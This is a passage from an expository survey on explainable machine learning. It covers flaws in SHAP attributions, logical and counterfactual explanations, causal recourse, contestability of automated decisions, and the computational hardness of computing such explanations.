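The case to explain is an urban honours student of science, for whom the tree predicts 1. Honours status settles the matter: every honours student gets 1, and no other student does. For the SHAP scores, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 12 combinations of features as equally likely. The average outputs for each set of known features are then as follows:

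| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| Urban | 5/3 |
| Science | 1/2 |
| Urban and science | 1/2 |
| Honours, with or without the others | 1 |

Shapley's formula gives honours status a weight of 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular feature and 1/3 for joining last:

(1/3)(1 − 17/12) + (1/6)(1 − 5/3) + (1/6)(1 − 1/2) + (1/3)(1 − 1/2) = 0

The same calculation gives 1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for science. Honours status, the only feature that matters to the prediction, scores zero, while the two that do not matter get non-zero scores. Honours status does change the expected output at every step, but it lowers that output when little is known and raises it when science is already known, and the changes cancel.

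The scores also depend on predictions for very different students. If the tree predicted 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7 for arts students without honours, the scores for the same science student would be 5/18 for honours, 1/36 for urban and −2/9 for science. Honours status would then rank first, even though the tree's predictions for honours students would be the same as before.

One objection is that the calculation treats class labels as numbers. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 were merely names for four categories, averaging them would be meaningless and renumbering them would change the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang name two causes of the problem: the use of class values, and the fact that the formula counts the contributions of all possible subsets of fixed features. Replacing the output with 1 for "one activity" and 0 for anything else gives the expected scores of 1/2, 0 and 0. In their story,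 however, the outputs are real counts of activities, and the scores correctly divide the gap between this student's 1 and the average of 17/12, though they don't show what made the prediction 1.

Similar conflicts occur when the only outputs are 0 and 1, so the objection does not remove all of them. One example is a rule that returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1, applied to a case where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The first feature guarantees the output regardless of the second. If all four inputs are equally likely, the first feature's score is 3/8 and the second's is −1/8. The negative score has a reasonable meaning, since a 0 in the second feature makes an output of 1 less likely when the first is unknown. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the reader means by "importance".

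In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that exact Shapley values can also rank a feature with no role in the prediction above one that has a role, and can give zero to a feature that has a role. They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features, and more than 99% had at least one of these problems for some input. None had the complete reversal seen in the college tree, where every feature that matters scores zero and all the others get nonzero scores. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they extend the proof beyond small examples to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

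### Explanations as logical guarantees

Marques-Silva and Huang prefer to explain predictions with sets of features instead of scores. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. To find one, a program can start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. If freeing a feature allows the prediction to change, the program fixes that feature again. For the honours student, the program can free both urban household and science, which leaves honours status as the explanation.

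A contrastive explanation is a smallest set, in the same sense, of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. For example, under the "at least one" rule with both features at 1, either feature alone guarantees the output, so there are two abductive explanations. Both features must change to change the output, so the only contrastive explanation contains both.

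A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The same features appear in the contrastive explanations, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it. Huang and Marques-Silva judge SHAP scores by this standard. It is demanding because the guarantee must hold for every possible combination of values, including combinations that never occur in reality. Checking it can require heavy computation, which Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge as a drawback.

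Some scores avoid this conflict. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a measure of importance that is built from contrastive explanations and respects relevance. Another option is to keep Shapley's formula but set the payoff v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never creates that guarantee, so irrelevant features always score zero. For the college tree, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. The problem therefore lies more in SHAP's value function than in Shapley's way of dividing a payoff. The new score still does not show how far the output would move if a feature changed, because it depends only on which sets of features guarantee the prediction.

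### Recourse requires jumps

A different limit applies to recourse, whatever formula produces the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which vary continuously with the input can fail to provide recourse near points where the right direction of change switches. Continuity is a natural robustness requirement because it gives nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations.

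A model with one feature illustrates why the two aims conflict. Suppose it approves applicants whose value is at most −1 or at least 1 and refuses the rest, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. An applicant at −0.5 can get approved only by lowering their value, so a useful attribution must be negative. An applicant at 0.5 has to raise it and needs a positive one. If the attribution changes continuously between these two applicants, it must be zero for someone in between. That person could reach at least one of the approved regions, but a zero attribution doesn't indicate which way to move. Giving everyone a usable direction requires the attribution to jump somewhere, and almost identical applicants on either side of the jump then get opposite advice.

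The argument assumes neither completeness nor linearity, and no choice of baseline or value function avoids it. But the failure it proves occurs only around the point where the direction switches, whereas the failure in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can occur at any input. The argument also assumes that each person receives a single attribution, so it does not apply to an explanation that can list both routes to approval.

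## Proofs and arguments about counterfactual explanations

Anyone who can run a model can check a counterfactual explanation of it. If the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of 40, they can run the model once on the changed input to see whether that is true. Counterfactuals mislead people in a different way from attributions. The statement is true, but the reader draws a false conclusion from it. For example, the reader may conclude that this was the change that mattered, or that making it in real life would get the loan approved.

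### One decision, many counterfactuals

The refused applicant in the loan example needs 5 more points. Any rise in income a and cut in debt b with 0.5a + b = 5 supplies them, so infinitely many counterfactuals lie on the approval threshold alone. The distance measure picks one, and it can depend on facts that have nothing to do with the applicant. The scaled measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend favoured a rise in income when the typical spread in the data was 10 for income and 2 for debt. If the spread of debt were 5, the distance of every mixture would be

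a/10 + b/5 = (0.5a + b)/5 = 1

and all of them would be equally near. Above 5, the search would return a cut in debt, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list this among the assumptions that people overlook: that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. The spread of incomes in a bank's files does not show how hard this applicant would find it to get a raise.

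Most search methods do not guarantee the nearest point, so they can also return counterfactuals with unnecessary changes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two changed versions of a loan application that both lead to approval. They are identical except that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who saw only the more distant version would think that her gender had counted against her. Any counterfactual shows that its changes were enough to alter the decision, but only a closest one shows that each change was needed.

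The choice also affects how people compare their treatment. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two refused applicants with similar finances. One is told that 10,000 more in salary would have brought approval, and the other that a co-signer and a better credit score would have. The paper treats such a difference as bias. It adds that for some groups the smallest change may involve a feature that is hard or impossible to change, such as educational background or age.

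### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In one well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Attackers can find such inputs by solving the same minimisation problem as Wachter and colleagues, so the nearest input that changes a decision may differ from the original only by a meaningless perturbation. Freiesleben shows a handwritten 0 that a network reads as a 5 because of scattered dots around it. The dots don't show what distinguishes the two digits. By contrast, a method that steers its search towards typical examples of each digit produced counterfactuals in which the lower-left line separates a 6 from a 5.

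Wachter and colleagues noticed the link between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but thought that adversarial examples differ from useful counterfactuals in relying on unsuitable distance measures and describing cases that could not occur. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. According to Freiesleben's account, they argue that a poorly chosen distance still yields a possible explanation, and that attackers have carried out adversarial attacks in real settings. Browne and Swift conclude that the two are formally equivalent and that the meaning of the features separates them. "Your income was 5,000 too low" is an explanation because people know what income is, whereas a list of changed pixel values is not.

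Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. A search can still find the nearest 9 to a given 3, which is a counterfactual, but there are no adversarial examples because no input fools the classifier. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. This separates the two definitions, but a search can't use the distinction because it has only the model's output, and recognising a misclassified point also requires its true label.

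The definition does help explain why the problem is worse for images than for tables. An image has so many pixels that the training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and pictures from different classes are usually far apart. A nearby point with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable there. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships, and changing only a few features tends to leave those relationships intact. Even so, counterfactuals for tables aren't always useful. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approval by reporting two more pets than she owns.

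Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared specific algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be, and checked the bounds on several real data sets.

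Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One account, which Freiesleben attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, is that models learn patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. If so, a counterfactual made of such patterns could describe the model accurately and still be meaningless to its reader.

### Changes that cause other changes

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income and savings, both in thousands, and approves those who score at least 90. Suppose also that savings are always half of income. An applicant who earns 40 has savings of 20 and scores 60. A search that changes income and holds savings fixed returns an increase of 30. But an increase of 20 is enough, because savings rise to 30 when income rises to 60, which brings the score to 90.

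Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the nearest changed input with the cheapest set of actions. Their method, causal recourse, needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. In their main example, a bank lends when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The plain method returns either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If people save 30% of their salary, the causal calculation has three steps:

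1. Find the applicant's remainder: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute what depends on it: the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes listed in a plain counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not affect any others. They also proved that, given a correct causal model, the best set of actions never takes more effort than the plain counterfactual's changes.

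Side effects can also work against the person. Barocas and colleagues point out that if a model counts length of employment as well as income, an applicant who changes jobs for higher pay may be refused again. An applicant who waits for a raise increases both income and length of employment, and so needs a smaller raise than the explanation indicated.

On a standard set of German credit records, the plain method's recommendation for one 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period according to the causal equations. For 50 refused applicants, the plain method's changes were on average 39% larger than the causal method's with a logistic regression and 65% larger with a decision tree, measured by dividing each change by the feature's range and adding the results. The comparison treats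 the causal equations as true, although Karimi and colleagues had fitted them to the records by linear regression.

Obtaining the true equations is the main difficulty. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proves that no amount or type of data can in general replace them, unless the changed features affect nothing else. For example, suppose A and B are features that are each 0 or 1, and the model approves only when both are 1. In one possible world, a hidden coin toss sets B, and A has no effect on it. In the other, the toss decides whether B copies A or takes the opposite value. In both worlds B is 1 half the time whatever A is, so even an experiment that sets A at random would give the same results in both. If a refused person with A = 0 and B = 1 changes A to 1, B stays at 1 in the first world and the model approves. In the second world, this person's toss made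 B the opposite of A, so B drops to 0 and the model refuses again.

Without the true equations, a method can offer only a probability of success. It can estimate this probability by assuming a particular form for the equations or by averaging the effect over similar people. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that such methods still assume a known causal diagram with no hidden common causes. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) allows hidden common causes when the features are categorical. Its method needs the diagram and the places where hidden causes may act, and returns upper and lower bounds on the expected effect of an action. If the lower bound is past the approval threshold, the action succeeds in expectation, but it may still fail for a particular person.

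### Approval without improvement

An action that guarantees a favourable prediction may not change the fact being predicted. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call getting the favourable prediction acceptance and changing the underlying fact for the better improvement. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, and turns away those it classifies as infected. The model's inputs include symptoms, so a counterfactual may suggest cough drops, which hide the symptoms without curing the infection. Causal recourse has the same weakness, because its equations relate the inputs to one another but leave out the infection.

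ICR adds the true outcome Y to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a, given the person's features) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome and γ is the required confidence. Only causes of the outcome can help, so the search can ignore symptoms and consider vaccination. With the full causal equations, the probability is specific to the person. With only the causal diagram and no hidden common causes, it is an average over people who share the characteristics that the action does not affect, such as those with the same zip code.

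König and colleagues argue that advice that doesn't lead to improvement is bad for both sides. A hospital that promises to honour such advice must misclassify people. A hospital that makes no promise may retrain its model on visitors who have taken cough drops, which would waste their effort. Fixing the model instead of the advice, by making it ignore symptoms, could reduce its accuracy because symptoms are highly predictive. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable.

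Improvement does not automatically lead to approval either. ICR uses the person's earlier features and the causal equations, while an ordinary model uses only the new features and may miss a real improvement. König and colleagues therefore design a second predictor for people who have acted on the advice. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, ICR led to both improvement and acceptance, unlike existing methods. Those results assume correct causal knowledge.

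### What a short explanation leaves out

Counterfactuals are deliberately short, so someone has to choose what they mention. Barocas and colleagues examine them alongside the lists of main reasons that US lenders give refused applicants, since both disclose a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that such explanations rely on many assumptions about people's lives. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, changing jobs or working longer hours. An applicant might be able to qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months of employment. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is better. Income is the useful feature to mention to someone who needs credit now and has an offer of a better-paid job.

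Counterfactual explanations also ignore the effects of a change outside the decision, so a change that helps someone get a loan could hurt them elsewhere in life. They assume that the model stays the same and that its score only rises or only falls as a feature increases. If a model approved incomes from 40 to 60 and refused higher ones, an applicant who aimed for 40 and reached 65 would still be refused.

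A bank that wants to give an applicant the most useful counterfactual must either decide what is best for the applicant or collect more private information to find out. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the explanation is meant to respect the applicant's autonomy. Choosing the counterfactual also gives the bank power it could use for its own benefit. Offering many counterfactuals, or letting applicants try their own, reduces that power but eventually reveals the model, which firms want to keep secret.

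### Axioms that cannot all hold

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set aside people's circumstances and ask what form a counterfactual can take. They consider models with finitely many feature values and define an explainer as a function that returns, for each case, a set of explanations, each a list of feature values. An explanation can list values that the case has, as in "if it had not been hot", or values that it lacks, as in "if it had been mild". They state nine axioms:

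| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | An explanation lists only values shared by every case with that decision. |
| Sceptical validity | Every case that differs from this one in exactly the listed values gets a different decision. |
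| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the case lacks. |
| Strong validity | No case that has the listed values gets the original decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into this case changes its decision. |

Their running example is a model that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
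|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven sets of axioms are incompatible, meaning that no explainer can satisfy all the axioms in the set for every model. Success belongs to all seven. Most of the conflicts already appear in a rule that approves people whose answers to two yes-or-no questions match:

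| Success conflicts with | Why |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality and coreness | "No, no" and "yes, yes" both lead to approval but have no value in common. |
| Feasibility and sceptical validity | For a reader on a freezing day, changing the temperature, the activity or both can still lead to the cinema. |
| Novelty and strong validity | Every value that "no, no" lacks occurs in "yes, yes", which gets the same decision. |
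| Non-triviality, feasibility and novelty | The explanation could list only values that the case both has and lacks. |
| Feasibility and weak validity | Replacing values with themselves changes nothing. |
| Non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility | "No, no" and "yes, yes" would need the same explanation, and they share no value. |
| Non-triviality, equivalence and novelty | No value is missing from both "no, no" and "yes, yes". |

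The compatible axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Two are necessary reasons, which list values whose removal changes the decision. The global type holds for a whole class. Every trip to the beach is on a hot day, so the decision cannot be the beach if the day is not hot. The local type holds for one case. If the friend likes climbing and the day is mild, changing the temperature to anything else rules out the mountain.

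The other three are sufficient reasons, which list values whose presence changes the decision. A global sufficient reason rules out a decision in every case, as heat rules out the cinema. A sceptical reason does the same using only values that the case lacks. A credulous reason needs to work only for the case being explained. For example, if someone whose activity is reading on a freezing day switches to skiing, the decision changes from cinema to mountain. Skiing doesn't rule out the cinema in every case, because a skier on a mild day still goes there.

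Nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, return credulous reasons. A credulous reason always exists, but a reader who generalises from it (for example, to "skiers don't go to the cinema") can be wrong. Based on earlier findings in cognitive science, Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. However, some cases have no necessary reason.

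### Counterfactuals as evidence against a decision

These arguments all concern recourse or understanding the model. Contesting a decision instead requires a reason to think it was wrong, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations rarely supply one. They distinguish three things: whether the applicant would repay, what decision the true probability of repayment supports given the applicant's features, and what the model decided from its own estimate and the recorded data. The model's decision is open to challenge if it conflicts with either of the first two.

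People usually hope that an explanation will clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data and found a refused applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The tree would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, just 38 more. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more money should help. The example is extreme because they chose the closest counterfactual among all refused applicants and deliberately overgrew the tree. The tree's accuracy was 68%, while calling everyone creditworthy would have scored about 70%.

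Even here, the clash does not show that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the two decisions is a mistake, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this limit with an invented model that has a single feature, x. The true probability of repayment equals x, and anyone above 0.5 should get the loan. The model's estimate is 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from there on:

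| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 has a counterfactual at 0.26. The difference in treatment reveals an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26.

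The same holds for LIME. At 0.60, LIME would show a higher x lowering the estimate, although a higher x actually raises the chance of repayment. If LIME fits the model closely enough, such a mismatch proves that some nearby estimate is wrong, but here every decision within 0.1 of the applicant is right.

Anchors, a third method, returns a rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for nearby cases. Here the rule could be "approve whenever x is between 0.26 and 0.74". This rule conflicts with the correct principle of refusing anyone below 0.5. The conflict reveals the error at 0.49 but gives no reason to reverse the decision at 0.55.

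All three results assume that the person's common sense is correct, but it may be wrong. For example, a bank can properly refuse an applicant aged 17 and approve an otherwise identical one aged 18. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that, since most models make errors somewhere, finding an error near the applicant's case is a weak reason to overturn a decision. They propose three other kinds of evidence.

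The same training process, with different random seeds or settings, can produce models that perform equally well but disagree about a particular person. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, then at least 30% of them are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is correct. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This doesn't mean that a refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the 30 that approve. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which supports reviewing the refusal more than reversing it.

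A decision may also rest on an error in the person's record. If correcting the record would change the decision, a bank that trusts its model has to accept the new result. People would need to see the data held about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

The last is evidence that the model never used, such as drafts and a version history from a student whom a school's software has flagged for cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that, in expectation, optimal decisions based on more features are wrong no more often than those based on fewer. If every error counts equally, this holds in general only when the decision threshold is one half. Suppose 85% of applicants repay and a bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%. It approves everyone and is wrong about 15% of them. If new evidence splits the applicants into two equal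 groups with chances of 79% and 91%, the bank refuses the first group and is wrong about 44% of all applicants. The bank may still be better off, because a threshold of 80% implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a missed good one. In practice, the model cannot process evidence it was not built for, so the person has to persuade a human being.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish information that is enough to overturn a decision from information that is enough to trigger a review. They count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the second, lower standard. An error in a case similar to the applicant's might then be useful, if it indicates a serious possibility of error in the applicant's own case.

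Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside and where counterfactuals are strongest. Suppose Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but Huang and Grote argue that he is entitled to rely on the counterfactual about race. It is direct evidence that the decision depended on race, and he need not show that the model misjudged his ability. A search designed for recourse would probably never return it, because recourse concerns features people can change, which often excludes those involved in discrimination. Checking protected features one at a time can also miss discrimination, since a model might reject an applicant who differed only in race or only in sex but accept one who differed in both. The number of combinations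 to check grows exponentially with the number of protected features.

In two of their other cases, counterfactuals work less well. A health model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual exposes the faulty assumption only to someone who knows enough medicine to recognise it. In the other case, Aisha is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but the bank might give her one about something else. It would be simpler and more reliable for the bank to check the record with her.

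Both papers therefore recommend letting people run their own queries on the model, but they differ on how far to trust the decision maker. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume a bank that wants to follow its own principles and will correct itself when shown good evidence. Huang and Grote expect a conflict of interest, in which a company may select counterfactuals that reveal nothing damaging. They accept that queries must be limited, since unlimited queries could expose private data or allow someone to copy the model. Because applicants may not know which queries to choose, Huang and Grote also propose that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help them. Employing case workers removes much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive.

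## Computing cost: hardness proofs and measured running times

When an applicant tests one alternative input, the bank runs its model once. Explanation methods need many more runs. For a model with 20 features, Shapley's formula uses 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of known features. If the interventional rule fills in the unknown features from 100 baseline rows, each subset takes 100 runs. At one millisecond per run, one exact SHAP explanation takes about 29 hours. Ten more features would multiply the time by 1,024, to more than three years.

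Exact enumeration is much faster on hardware that runs many inputs at once. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) enumerated all the feature subsets for a neural network trained on the German credit records, using 100 baseline rows and an NVIDIA L40S graphics processor (GPU). The median time was 9 seconds. For datasets with more features, the same program ran out of the GPU's 48 GB of memory. Sarpong and Commey also put the practical limit for exact enumeration at about 20 features.

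For the linear loan model, multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the average for that feature gave the exact SHAP values without going through any subsets. Complexity theorists have worked out which other models allow such shortcuts and which almost certainly don't.

### NP-hard and #P-hard problems

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. If the power is three, doubling the number of features multiplies the time by eight. Enumerating all subsets of the features takes exponential time, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets.

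Many problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. A standard example is deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions like "A or B or not C". Checking one setting is easy, but 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ settings. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way, given a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. #P-hard problems, the counterpart for counting, are at least as hard as counting the settings that meet all the conditions, which is enough to determine whether any exist.

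SHAP values contain a count of this kind. Take a model that returns 0 or 1 and has n independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output, so

number of inputs with output 1 = 2ⁿ × (output for the case − sum of the attributions)

For the rule "at least one of two features is 1", the attributions for a case with output 1 were 3/8 and −1/8, which sum to 1/4. Subtracting that sum from the output and multiplying by the number of possible inputs gives 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3, which is the number of inputs for which the rule returns 1. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses this identity to prove hardness. A fast way to compute SHAP values would also give a fast way to count the inputs for which a rule returns 1,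 and for many kinds of rules that counting is #P-hard.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing SHAP values is no harder than computing the model's average output if features are independent. For yes-or-no features, their method raises every feature's probability of matching the explained case by a chosen amount and records the new average output. Each amount gives one equation, in which each unknown is a total over all feature subsets of one size. With 20 features, 40 of these average outputs determine one feature's SHAP value.

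Linear regression and decision trees are easy to average. For linear regression, the average output is the output for the average input. For a decision tree, it is the sum of the leaves' values, each multiplied by the chance of reaching that leaf. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and averaging that probability is #P-hard. An analyst can avoid this problem by explaining the log odds, which are the weighted sum itself, though fewer readers will understand attributions on that scale.

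### Which models allow exact SHAP values

These early proofs covered conditional SHAP, which equals interventional SHAP when features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues extended the results to other value functions and to correlated features:

| Model | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or tree ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, NP-hard for averages over recorded data |
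| Tree ensemble that votes on a class | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The choice between the interventional and conditional rules affects how hard SHAP values are to compute as well as what they mean. Under the interventional rule, a program can process each baseline row separately, whereas the conditional rule requires a different set of records for each subset of features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP is intractable even for trivial classifiers if all the features depend on one common variable.

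Adding and voting differ because Shapley required the attributions for a sum to equal the sum of the attributions. If an ensemble adds its trees' outputs, a program can therefore explain each tree separately and add the results. This doesn't work for a majority vote, and Marzouk and colleagues show why by building a vote that encodes a list of conditions. For each of m conditions, such as "A or B or not C", they build a small tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and an extra feature X is 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble returns 1 only if X is 1 and every condition holds. All features are 1 in the case to explain and 0 in the baseline, so each subset of known features corresponds to one setting of the variables. X gets a positive SHAP value if some setting meets all the conditions, and zero otherwise.

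*Additive Models Explained* (2025) found the same divide in models that add up a separate function of each feature. SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time when such a model outputs a number, such as the score behind a decision, but computing them is intractable when the model outputs the decision itself as a class.

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues proved hardness even with a single baseline, the simplest of the three rules. Their proof uses weighted voting, in which deciding whether a particular voter can ever change the result is already intractable. A network can represent such a vote, and its SHAP values can be used to tell whether that voter matters. To find what makes the problem hard, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. They found that SHAP can be computed in polynomial time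 if the networks' width is limited, but that limiting the number of layers does not help. They also proved that exact SHAP for trees and linear models can be computed efficiently in parallel. With enough processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

### Estimates that are close in one sense only

Practitioners estimate SHAP values for neural networks every day. This is consistent with the hardness proofs because the difficulty depends on whether the error must be small in absolute terms or relative to the attribution. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, adding a feature to a randomly chosen subset changes the output by at most 1, so the average over 10,000 random trials has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. An absolute error of 0.01 is small for an attribution of 0.3, but it makes an estimate useless when the attribution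 is 0.0001.

Guaranteeing a small error relative to the attribution itself is much harder. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied rules of the form "approve if A and B, or if C and D". A fast randomised algorithm can estimate, to within any chosen percentage, how many inputs such a rule accepts. They proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no such algorithm exists for the rule's SHAP values, even if every clause joins at most two features, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can separate features whose scores are far apart, but it doesn't guarantee the correct order for features with nearly equal scores.

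### Finding the nearest counterfactual

For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, a program can find the smallest change by flipping the feature that helps most, then the next, until the score crosses the threshold. For a decision tree, it can go through the leaves with the desired decision and pick the one that takes the least change to reach. Artelt and colleagues collected what is known about other models:

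| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Nearest plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Decision diagram (a tree whose branches can rejoin) | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble that adds outputs | NP-hard | Unknown |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | NP-complete |

ReLU units, the usual building blocks of neural networks, return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the right-hand column, the plausibility test is itself a neural network, so finding a realistic counterfactual can be hard even for a linear model. For ReLU networks, it is also NP-hard to find a counterfactual that works under several possible successor models.

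Attributions and counterfactuals are not always hard to compute for the same models. SHAP values for a tree ensemble's score can be computed in polynomial time because the algorithm can process each tree separately. Finding a counterfactual is hard because it has to account for all the trees at once, and the conditions for reaching the best leaf in one tree may contradict those in another. For logistic regression, computing SHAP values for the predicted probability is #P-hard, but finding the nearest counterfactual is easy because the decision depends only on the weighted sum of the features.

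Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximate counterfactuals can be hard to compute when the features are yes-or-no. They consider Wachter and colleagues' objective, which adds the squared prediction error to λ times a penalty for changing the input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum of this objective, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for tree ensembles that average their trees, and for nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar known cases.

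A small network makes it easier to see how so loose a guarantee can fail. For the condition "A or B or not C", a single unit can compute

penalty = max(0, C − A − B)

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Let the network return 1 minus the sum of the penalties for a whole list of conditions, and search for an input with output 1. If some setting meets all the conditions, the squared error can be zero, and only λ times the cost remains. If none does, the squared error is at least 1. With a tiny λ, the two minimum values differ by an enormous factor. Even a very crude approximation would therefore reveal whether the conditions can all hold, which is NP-hard to decide.

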